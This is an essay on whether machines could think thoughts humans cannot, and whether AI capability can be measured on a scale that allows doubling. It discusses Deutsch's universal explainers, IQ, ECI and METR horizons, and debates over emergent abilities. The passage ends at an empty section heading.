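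We would expect to feel no gap in our thinking whether or not such ideas exist, so the possibility is hard to dismiss and equally hard to support. Unlike the dog, we can ask in general terms whether some ideas are beyond us. This shows that we can reflect on our limits, but not that we have none.

### Whether a machine would escape

Even if some truths are beyond human grasp, it does not follow that any machine could reach them. Some might be beyond the grasp of every possible mind, or within reach only of minds that nobody will ever build. A machine could also have different gaps from ours, and be unable to grasp some things that people find obvious.

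Wolpert's argument about human mathematics also applies to digital machines. If human mathematics is limited because it consists of finite strings of symbols, then an AI running on an ordinary computer is limited in the same way, because such a computer only transforms finite strings. Wolpert mentions machines that would compute in ways no ordinary computer can, but nobody has built one. He also predicts that AI systems making automated contracts with one another will soon behave in ways that humans can't work out even in theory. But the theorem behind that prediction applies to any computer, so the AIs couldn't reliably work out the result either. Wolfram suspects that some pure abstractions are beyond anything that works like a brain, whatever its size.

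Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect at least some machines to have kinds of minds that evolution couldn't produce. Evolution builds in small steps, each of which must be useful at the time. It can't easily make two changes that help together but do harm separately, whereas a designer can plan both at once. There may therefore be whole families of possible minds that no sequence of animals could have led to. Designers are limited by their own concepts, but modern AI developers don't specify most of what a model learns. They train it and then try to find out what it has learned, so a model could acquire a concept that none of them had.

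## The view that human thought has no ceiling of kind

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks machines will never have an idea that people could not also understand. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can explain anything that has an explanation. People know different things and think at different speeds, but on this view human minds can in principle understand any explanation.

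According to the online summary *Book Review*, Deutsch considers an explanation good if it accounts for what we observe and is hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes because a goddess misses her daughter is easy to vary, since another god with another grief would explain winter equally well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is hard to vary, and it also implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter. Deutsch's claim is only about explanations. He doesn't say that people can know every fact or have every experience, so our inability to see ultraviolet light as a bee does is not a counterexample.

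### From universal machines to universal explainers

The idea comes from computer science. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such machine, now known as a universal Turing machine, can imitate any other if its tape describes the other machine's rules. Apart from their limited memory, ordinary computers are universal in the same sense, which is why one computer can run both a chess program and a tax program.

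Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think whatever an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can make up for both. He rejects the worry that machines might one day be to us as we are to insects.

In online debates, people often present the argument as a story about a single great step in evolution. Somewhere between honeybees and humans, brains acquired complex language and abstract symbols and became able to learn anything learnable. On this view, there can be no second step, because human thought is already fully general. A superintelligence would then be like a very clever person with faster thoughts, a much larger memory and the ability to do many things at once.

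The theory of computation has a last step of this sort, the Turing machine. A device with a fixed number of internal states can't check whether the brackets match in a formula of any length, because with enough open brackets it loses count. A Turing machine can keep the count on its tape. Adding more tapes makes it faster but doesn't let it compute anything new. If minds are similar, humans may already have reached the last step.

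### A theorem about machines and a conjecture about minds

Turing's result is a theorem, but Deutsch's conclusion needs two further claims.

One assumption behind this view is that thinking is computation. Genewein and colleagues call it a widely accepted conjecture that Turing machines can simulate every physical process. They mention a dissenter, Roger Penrose, who has proposed that understanding consciousness may require physics that no computer can reproduce. The forum post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes Deutsch as saying that he proved the universality of computation in the 1980s, using quantum theory. Such a proof holds only if the physics it assumes is correct. Even then, it shows that a computer could simulate a brain, but Deutsch needs a brain to be able to do whatever a computer can. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any program step by step,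 so in that limited sense a brain can.

The other claim is that a mind able to run any computation can also form any explanation. This is much harder to defend, because many systems can run any computation but explain nothing. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on, and a large enough grid is capable of universal computation. An ant's brain may be universal too. Defenders reply that people can learn how a universal computer works and ants can't, so an ant might have universal hardware without being a universal learner. That distinction is reasonable, but it means Turing's theorem no longer explains what separates people from ants. The difference must lie in the software, and no theorem shows that human software can learn everything.

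Deutsch's case for the software comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. People create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and Deutsch argues that every thinking being, biological or artificial, must do it in fundamentally the same way. Even if he is right, thinkers who share this method might not reach the same ideas, because criticism can't supply a guess that a mind never makes. McGinn's cognitive closure would mean that there are some guesses humans can't make, and Deutsch needs a reason to think there are none.

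It is also unclear who is universal. If universality is all or nothing, then either everyone has it or there is a line within the range of human ability, and nobody has said where. Deutsch appears to think that everyone has it. He argues that even our ancestors before modern humans were thinkers, because copying complex behaviour, such as making a fire, required guessing what each action was for. Yet they made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. Deutsch blames their cultures, which he thinks trained children so harshly to conform that as adults they couldn't even want to try something new. He may be right, but if a species can be universal and still explain almost nothing for that long, it is hard to say what failure would count as evidence of a ceiling.

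### What tools add to a brain

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on Turing. They object that people who compare us with dogs usually picture a single unaided human brain, whereas scientists have writing, mathematics, instruments and one another. Nobody could model the climate in their head, but scientists do it with equations and computers. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though Boudry and colleagues think the scientific community as a whole does. They argue that because such aids can be combined in endless ways, anyone who calls a mystery permanent should have to show that no possible combination would help.

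No one could ever show that, since it would mean surveying every future tool. The demand may be fair, but our inability to meet it is not evidence that mysteries don't exist. Even an endless supply of tools may leave some things out of reach. Our notation for whole numbers, for example, can name infinitely many numbers but cannot name one half. People solved that problem by inventing fractions, which is the kind of success Boudry and colleagues have in mind, but it doesn't follow that such inventions will eventually reach everything.

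They also distinguish between having an accurate theory of something and grasping that theory intuitively, both of which people often call understanding. A tesseract, for example, is the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. A square has 4 corners, a cube has 8 and a tesseract has 16. Mathematicians can also work out that a tesseract has 32 edges and 24 square faces, but it is doubtful that any of them can picture one.

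In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Vlerick and Boudry use this distinction against McGinn. Quantum mechanics makes very accurate predictions, even though it may never make intuitive sense to anyone that a particle can be in two places at once. McGinn's arguments show at most that the true theory of consciousness would baffle us in the same way, and people might still be able to find it, write it down and test it. Bafflement can also fade, as it did with the idea that the Earth moves, which was once as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics is now. Vlerick and Boudry admit that they have refuted only McGinn's argument and that human minds may still be closed to something.

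This is a good reply to McGinn, but it allows that humans could have access to a subject without grasping it, which matters for AI. Suppose a machine discovered a theory that people could write down, test and use, but never grasp. Vlerick and Boudry would say that we had access to the subject. But if the machine did grasp the theory, it would be having a thought that we could only use, and many people would describe that as thinking humans cannot imagine.

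### Whether an untranslatable way of thinking makes sense

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a completely alien way of thinking is coherent. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, explains the argument. If beings had concepts that fit the world but had nothing in common with ours, most of what they said would have to be true, yet we would be unable to translate it. Their way of thinking would be "largely true but not translatable", in Davidson's words. He argued that we don't understand what truth in a language means apart from translation.

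Davidson relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a definition of truth for a language must imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half translates the German sentence, so we could not write such a statement for a sentence that nobody could translate.

Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by considering people who never develop past a mental age of nine. We understand some truths that they never will. There could be beings as far above us as we are above these people, who understand truths that we never could. Most people can follow this comparison easily, which suggests that the idea of truths beyond human understanding makes sense.

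Edward objects that Nagel only explains why the idea seems natural and never answers the argument from Tarski. But Edward also shows that Davidson's claim is weaker than it looks, because a truth can be expressible in someone's language and still be beyond that person's understanding. In his example, a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign because the opponent can force checkmate in four moves. The players explain this and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow and never will, even though the explanation uses only concepts the child already has, such as "king" and "move".

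Davidson's argument counts only against the strongest sense of "unimaginable", a concept that no human language could express. There could still be thoughts that our language could express but that are too large or complicated for us to follow, so Davidson could be right about translation and Nagel about understanding. Defenders of closure can also deny that truth depends on what we can translate, and we might mistake a truly alien language for noise.

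Nagel's example is a harder problem for Deutsch than for Davidson. Deutsch thinks children must already be creative and critical thinkers, because otherwise they couldn't learn to speak. By his account, then, someone who stayed at a mental age of nine would be a universal explainer, and would need only more time, memory or interest to understand general relativity. Few physics teachers would find that easy to believe. Deutsch could reply that such a person lacks universality, but then he would have to say where the line is and why the rest of us are above it.

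### Carrying out the steps and understanding them

Edward's child could use pencil and paper to check that every reply open to the losing player ends in checkmate. The child would then know the explanation was correct but might still not see why. AI raises the same question, on a far larger scale, of whether someone who can check an explanation can also understand it.

A language model that uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to produce each word-piece does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 200 billion operations. A word-piece is a short chunk of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. A person doing one operation a second without rest would need over 6,300 years to do the same work. The table compares this with a model that writes 50 word-pieces a second, and with eight billion people who divide the work perfectly.

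| Output | The model | One person | Eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word-piece | 0.02 seconds | 6,300 years | 25 seconds |
| 1,000 word-pieces (a page or two) | 20 seconds | 6.3 million years | 7 hours |
| 1 million word-pieces (several long books) | 5.6 hours | 6.3 billion years | 290 days |

The last figure for one person exceeds the age of the Earth. The parameters alone would fill 400,000 books of 500 pages, with 500 numbers on each page.

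As computation, this is a difference of degree. The person does the same operations as the model, and so could in principle produce any output the model can. Vinge's dog could not do this, however fast its brain ran. But the person would take 6,300 years to produce one word-piece, and could do it without knowing what the text was about or even what language it was in. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word of Chinese.

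Several people in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* object to Deutsch on these grounds. They say that when they understand something, they can form opinions about it, fit it into their picture of the world and rework it for other purposes. One of them points out that a kindergarten child could learn to carry out the steps of formal logic without any idea what they were for. A child who forgot a step couldn't work it out again and might not even notice it was missing.

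People can also understand things without computing them. The Ackermann function has a definition a few lines long, but its value for inputs of 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. For inputs of 5 and 5, the value has too many digits for anyone to write down, yet students can understand why the function grows so fast.

People can compute and understand independently of each other, so Deutsch can't derive his conclusion about minds from Turing's theorem. The conclusion may still be true, but it has to rest on the conjecture about explanations.

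Deutsch answers, in a passage quoted in the same discussion, that if all we lack is speed and memory, we can understand with the help of computers, just as people have long understood the world with the help of pencil and paper. His critics reply that a pencil helped Einstein because the important results ended up in his head, where he could reason further with them. A computer doesn't help in this way if all the important results stay inside it. Hardware joined to the brain might, but the person who then understood would have a very different mind from ours.

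Part of the disagreement is therefore about who counts as human. Edward reads Nagel's "us" as leaving out anyone whose mental faculties are dramatically better than ours. Deutsch expects technology to speed up human thought along with machine thought, and he counts any being that can create explanations as a person. Nagel and Deutsch could agree about everything an enhanced brain would understand and still disagree about whether human thought has a ceiling.

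For people as they are now, the hardest explanation to understand would be one with thousands of parts that make sense only together. A machine with enough working memory could consider them all at once. A person could check each part, but more time might not help, because we forget the early parts before we reach the last. People have often got around this by inventing a concept that combines many parts into one, as algebra expresses endless separate sums in a single line. If every large explanation can be condensed enough for a person to hold in mind, Deutsch is right in practice as well as in principle. If some can't, the difference between human and machine thought is still one of degree, but within an eighty-year life it would have much the same effect as a difference in kind.

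### Limits on every mind

Some limits would apply to a superintelligence as much as to us, and Genewein and colleagues list several, including two from logic. Alan Turing proved that no computer, however powerful, can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel proved that if a computer could list a consistent set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, some true statements about numbers cannot be proved from those axioms.

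Other problems are solvable in principle but take too long. Suppose a planner must make 300 yes-or-no choices and wants the best combination. There are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Each extra choice doubles the number, so a computer a billion times faster could handle only 30 more choices in the same time. This gives Deutsch's side some support, because an enormous advantage in speed can sometimes achieve very little.

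But that calculation assumes that the computer tries every combination. Genewein and colleagues note that theoretical limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods can do far better in practice. A more intelligent system might mainly be better at choosing where to search. Some of the limits are also unproven. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain search problems take exponentially long in the worst case.

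Physics imposes limits on size and energy. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to travel the length of the Earth's diameter, and in that time an ordinary processor goes through more than a hundred million cycles. A computer as wide as the Earth could therefore think quickly in each of its parts but only slowly as a whole. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. This still allows a great deal of computation, since a perfectly efficient computer running on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, could erase roughly 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

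Some systems are also hard to predict because nobody can measure them exactly and small errors grow. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Where simulation isn't accurate enough, as with many living things and economies, even a superintelligence would have to run experiments and wait for the results.

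These limits show that no mind could know or do everything, but not that humans are anywhere near the top. The speed of light limits both snails and rockets, yet rockets are much faster. Genewein and colleagues add that the limits don't easily settle whether a superintelligence could do some particular thing, such as "curing" ageing. Vlerick and Boudry don't count a limit as cognitive closure if it would stop even a god-like mind, so limits that every mind shares can neither support nor refute McGinn's claim.

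## Whether intelligence has a unit that can double

People sometimes predict machines a thousand times as intelligent as a person. This only means something if intelligence has a unit and a zero, as weight does. The claim that AI capability grows exponentially also requires a unit and a zero, because a quantity can't double without them.

### Rankings, intervals and ratios

"Twice as intelligent" has a meaning only if intelligence is measured on a ratio scale, which has equal units and a true zero. Weight has both, so a 10-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a 5-kilogram one, and this is still true in pounds. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, which has equal units but no true zero. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are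 68 and 50, and the ratio is no longer two. A ranking, such as the finishing order of a race, doesn't show the size of the gaps, since the runner in second place may have lost by a second or by an hour.

IQ does not give intelligence a unit that can double. Test designers rank people by their results and then assign numbers so that the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than about 84% of people gets 115, and someone who does better than about 98% gets 130. If the designers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the person with 130 would have 700, which is 40% above the average instead of 30%. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are also equal only by convention, because the designers chose a bell curve without measuring equal amounts of intelligence.

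The choice of scale also determines the shape of a growth curve. Suppose that an AI system's time horizon doubles every year:

| Year | Horizon in hours | Logarithm of the horizon (base 2) | 2 to the power of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 256 |

The horizon grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and the last column grows faster than any exponential. All three put the four years in the same order. If we know only the order, we can renumber any steadily rising curve to make it straight or exponential, so anyone who claims that ability grows exponentially needs a reason to prefer one scale over the others.

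### One trend on two axes

The best models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) have risen in a roughly straight line since 2024, by about 14 to 15 points a year. Over the same period, their time horizons, as measured by METR, have doubled every few months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how the index works. No single benchmark can compare an early model with a recent one, because the early model fails almost everything on a hard test and the recent one gets almost everything right on an easy test. They therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The formula for the expected score is:

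score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the real scores. Results from models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark put the two on the same scale. The method resembles item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers, but it uses a model's average score on each benchmark instead.

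The scale has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. It has no natural unit either, because doubling all these numbers and halving the slopes would also leave the scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which is 66% higher. For the public index, the group rescaled the numbers to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. That puts GPT-4 at about 125, so GPT-5 is only 20% higher.

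Epoch AI calls a value on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) "an abstract number" on its own and converts it back into expected test results. In its data, for example, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

The gaps between ECI values mean more than the ratios, but they depend on the formula. With a slope of 1, score increases from 50% to 73%, 73% to 88%, 88% to 95% and 95% to 98% count as equal gains in capability. Statisticians often use another formula, based on the bell curve, that gives a graph of almost the same shape. Under that formula, the first step is about 1.4 times as large as the last, so a model that improved steadily under the first formula would be slowing down under the second. The effect on the index is probably smaller, because most models have some scores near the middle,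 where the two formulas nearly agree.

Ho and colleagues also worked out how capability relates to METR's horizons:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Capability accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, which is a good but imperfect fit. The table compares the formula's results with METR's estimates from its enlarged set of tasks.

| Model | Capability C | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
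|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

By this formula, a model's horizon doubles when its capability rises by 0.19, or about four and a half points on the public index. A gain of 14 to 15 points a year therefore doubles the horizon in a little under four months, which is close to METR's recent trend. The steady line and the steep exponential largely show the same progress on different vertical axes, so neither can be used to refute the other.

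The ECI line is straight only within the recent period. When Ho and colleagues let the slope change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.35 units per year until then and 0.69 per year afterwards. They are cautious about this method because it wrongly detected acceleration an average of 38% of the time in simulations that had none.

### Whether every doubling of the horizon is the same step

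Hours form a ratio scale, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one. But doubling the hours may not always take the same gain in ability. METR's formula assumes that it does, because it treats a task's difficulty for an AI as rising by a fixed amount whenever the time a human needs doubles. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

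In this model, each system has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between the two. A task's difficulty is the typical difficulty of tasks that take humans the same amount of time, plus an adjustment if the task is unusually easy or hard. Typical difficulty follows a curve that can rise at any rate as tasks get longer but can never fall. Fitting the model to the results gives a curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI.

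The curve is close to METR's straight line for most task lengths, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. A system therefore needed little extra ability to get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, and much more to get from 30 minutes to five hours, although both gains are tenfold and have the same height on METR's chart.

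To test whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both of their versions did better than METR's straight-line method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which mostly date from the GPT-4 era. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch matters more for interpreting the middle of the chart than its latest points.

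Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential rise in the measured horizon. When they plotted their own estimates of ability, after adjusting the zero and the unit, the estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading. But if ability is the logarithm of the horizon, it has grown roughly linearly.

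The conversion could also change for longer tasks. METR's longest tasks take a person about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the curve flattens or steepens beyond that. If month-long projects are barely harder for AI than week-long ones, the horizon could quadruple with little gain in ability. In some other fields, how long a task takes a person is only weakly correlated with whether AI succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's results on video tasks and those of Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of paid work.

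### The missing vertical axis

Some writers on online forums go further and argue that no chart of general AI capability can have a meaningful vertical axis. For a score to indicate capability, it has to measure some skill accurately, and that skill has to correspond to whatever we mean by capability. A higher score usually does indicate more capability, but the size of the gap between two scores usually doesn't show how much more. A pianist who plays five wrong notes in a sonata is probably better than one who plays ten, but nobody would call her twice as good.

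On this argument, the exponential in METR's data may come from how the time people need for a task grows with its difficulty. Suppose that a task at each level of difficulty consists of three tasks from the level below, so that tasks at successive levels take a person 1, 3, 9 and 27 minutes. An AI system that climbs one level a year triples its horizon every year, but its progress could equally be described as linear. Treating hours as the true measure of ability also has strange results. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and its successor, released about three months later, at about 12 hours. If ability is proportional to the horizon, that upgrade was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

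Someone who takes hours literally could accept this. Perhaps recent gains really are larger than all earlier ones, and our intuition compresses them as our ears compress differences in loudness. Data on horizons can't settle the disagreement, because both sides predict the same horizons.

The ECI and the time horizon may share a flaw. Both sped up around 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but newer tests of mathematics, programming and long tasks may separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply than older tests did. If so, steady progress would look faster once models reached the newer tests, and the agreement between the two measures would be weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

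By this argument, people can't infer from a curve's shape that intelligence itself is exploding or stalling. But the choice of axis doesn't change the date on which a system first writes a working compiler or proves a particular theorem, and people can still compare systems on a specific task in that task's own units, such as errors per thousand lines of code.

### A score with a real zero

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale that doesn't depend on any particular set of tests. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that observes and acts, and an environment is anything that responds and gives rewards. The definition doesn't list required abilities, so useful abilities that no human has would also count.

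The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the score of the agent π. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

If there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simplest, 0.4 in the next and nothing in the last would score 0.2 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.25. An agent that scored 0.125 would earn half the weighted reward, and in that definite sense it would be half as intelligent.

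But the score cannot keep doubling. A perfect agent in this small world would score only about 0.41, so the agent with 0.25 can't double its score even once. In the full version the weights add up to no more than 1, so an agent that starts at 0.1 can double its score at most three times. Any exponential growth in the score must soon flatten, as it does on an ordinary test, even if the agent can do more and more in the world. For example, mastering an environment that takes 100 bits to describe adds less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth to the total.

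AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined, sets the upper limit. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible and the simpler ones as more likely. It adjusts these probabilities after each observation and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. No agent can get a higher weighted average reward across all the environments, though other agents can get more in some of them.

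Nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) describes a preliminary attempt at a practical test. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, note that approximations to AIXI improve with more computing power, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal gain in score.

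The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, because it affects the length of each program. Changing to a language that shortens one environment's program by ten bits multiplies that environment's weight by about a thousand. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this may matter in practice, and that an average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for a system that has to be useful in ours. The score shows that a ratio scale for intelligence is logically possible, but it doesn't provide a number that anyone can plot.

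### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use nearly the same definition of intelligence as Legg and Hutter, the capacity to achieve goals in environments, but draw the opposite conclusion. They think there are too many kinds of goal and environment, and that any way of weighting them is arbitrary. For any formula that reduces them to one number, other equally plausible formulas give very different numbers. They argue that if there is no single ordering from less to more intelligent, whatever is growing exponentially can't be intelligence.

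The choice of weights can change even which system ranks higher, which is a worse problem than lacking a unit. Suppose one system scores 90 in translation and 30 in planning, while another scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, the first has the higher average, 60 to 55. If planning counts double, the second is ahead, by about 57 to 50.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same subject. They think it may never be roughly human overall at any stage. They also warn against treating a single failure as proof of stupidity. An image classifier that mislabels a slightly altered picture may be responding consistently to features people can't see, and we still consider people intelligent even though optical illusions fool them.

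Benchmark results fit a single number better than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument suggests. Ho and colleagues found that one capability value per model accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, on average, across benchmarks with more than 25 results. People's results on different mental tests are also positively correlated, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. But the exceptions fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument. Claude models scored higher than their overall capability predicted on a programming benchmark and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

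A correlation found in one group also may not hold in another. Today's leading language models have similar designs and training, so they tend to be good at similar things, and a very different kind of machine might not fit the pattern. The objection matters less when comparing successive models. If a new model beats its predecessor at nearly everything, almost any choice of weights will rank it higher, though the size of the improvement still depends on the weights.

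### What can double

Money is a ratio scale, so we can measure how fast costs fall without a theory of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, and another that it has fallen thirteenfold a year. Prices have probably fallen faster than the underlying computing costs, because competition between sellers also lowers prices.

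The training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability is also a ratio quantity, and relabelling the levels doesn't change it, but it is hard to measure. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that it falls to a sixth each year. Their results range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement, largely because the estimated benefit of extra compute differs between the model families they used.

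Working time can double in two senses. The longest task a system can complete may go from one day to two, or the total work AI does in a month may go from one million hours to two million. The second could come entirely from running more copies of the same system.

Research output can double if people count something definite, such as computer-checked proofs, although a thousand minor theorems may be worth less than one important one. Measuring the pace of research by the ECI avoids counting papers but brings back the problem of equal intervals. Anthropic's speed-up figure of 1.9, for example, compares how fast its models' scores rose in two periods on its internal version of the ECI. An interval scale allows that comparison, just as a room can warm twice as fast in one hour as in another. But a different scoring formula could change the figure, and perhaps push it past Anthropic's threshold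 of two, without any change in the models.

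## Whether AI abilities arrive gradually or at thresholds

How researchers score a test can also determine whether an ability seems to grow gradually or appear all at once. This affects the case for a threshold above the human level, because the best-known evidence that AI systems cross thresholds at all is sudden jumps in their test scores.

### The first reports of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. One of its examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training compute grew by several factors of ten. Accuracy then rose sharply in the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained with about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. Google's LaMDA models improved similarly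 at 10^23 operations and 68 billion parameters.

Such jumps suggested that nobody could predict a larger model's abilities by testing smaller ones. In another test, Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing, with about eight times the compute and no major change of design.

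But size alone didn't determine when an ability appeared. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing on 14 tasks where the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has 20 symbols and counts as correct only if all 20 are right. A model that gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

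| Accuracy per symbol | Average number of wrong symbols | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The model makes fewer mistakes in each row than in the one before, but its score stays near zero for much of the improvement and then rises sharply. The constant-failure-rate model of METR's time horizons uses the same arithmetic. A small test exaggerates the effect. At an accuracy of 0.80 per symbol, a model has about a 31% chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions, so it can easily seem to lack the ability.

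Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests and the source of many reported cases, appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave full or no credit for a multiple-choice answer.

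Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six of their tasks, they found that small models assigned more and more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They doubted that this was the whole explanation, because it didn't explain why the scores rose when they did.

### When the jump is what matters

One invalid step can ruin a proof, and one wrong character can stop a program from running, just as a password with 19 of its 20 characters correct doesn't open anything. For people who need a finished proof or program, the all-or-nothing score is the useful one, and gradual improvement in the model can suddenly change what they can do with it.

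Before this sort of jump, the ability is weak rather than absent, so the jump isn't a threshold in the sense of critical mass. Someone who has been measuring accuracy on the parts can also predict it. The jump can come early where a computer can check the answers. A model that gets 1% of the 20-symbol answers right would produce at least one correct answer in 200 independent attempts about 90% of the time. Someone with an automatic checker could therefore already rely on a model that seems nearly useless when tested with single attempts.

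### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Some jumps remain when researchers give partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of different sizes on the same mixture of text and compared their abilities with their loss, or average prediction error. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were school and professional exams and mathematics problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2.

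For the two exam sets, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to the right answer, which can rise by any small amount. It also stayed flat until about the same loss. But the Brier score, a measure of squared error that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, improved before the threshold. Du and colleagues discount this because the Brier score can improve without a real gain on the task. They may be right, but whether a jump appears can still depend on which smooth score researchers use.

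Du and colleagues suggest that four of the tests have a threshold because they are harder than the other eight. The exams, for example, require broader knowledge. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and type of model. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar result in toy models, which acquired a particular recall ability at about the same loss whatever their size.

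### Luck in training

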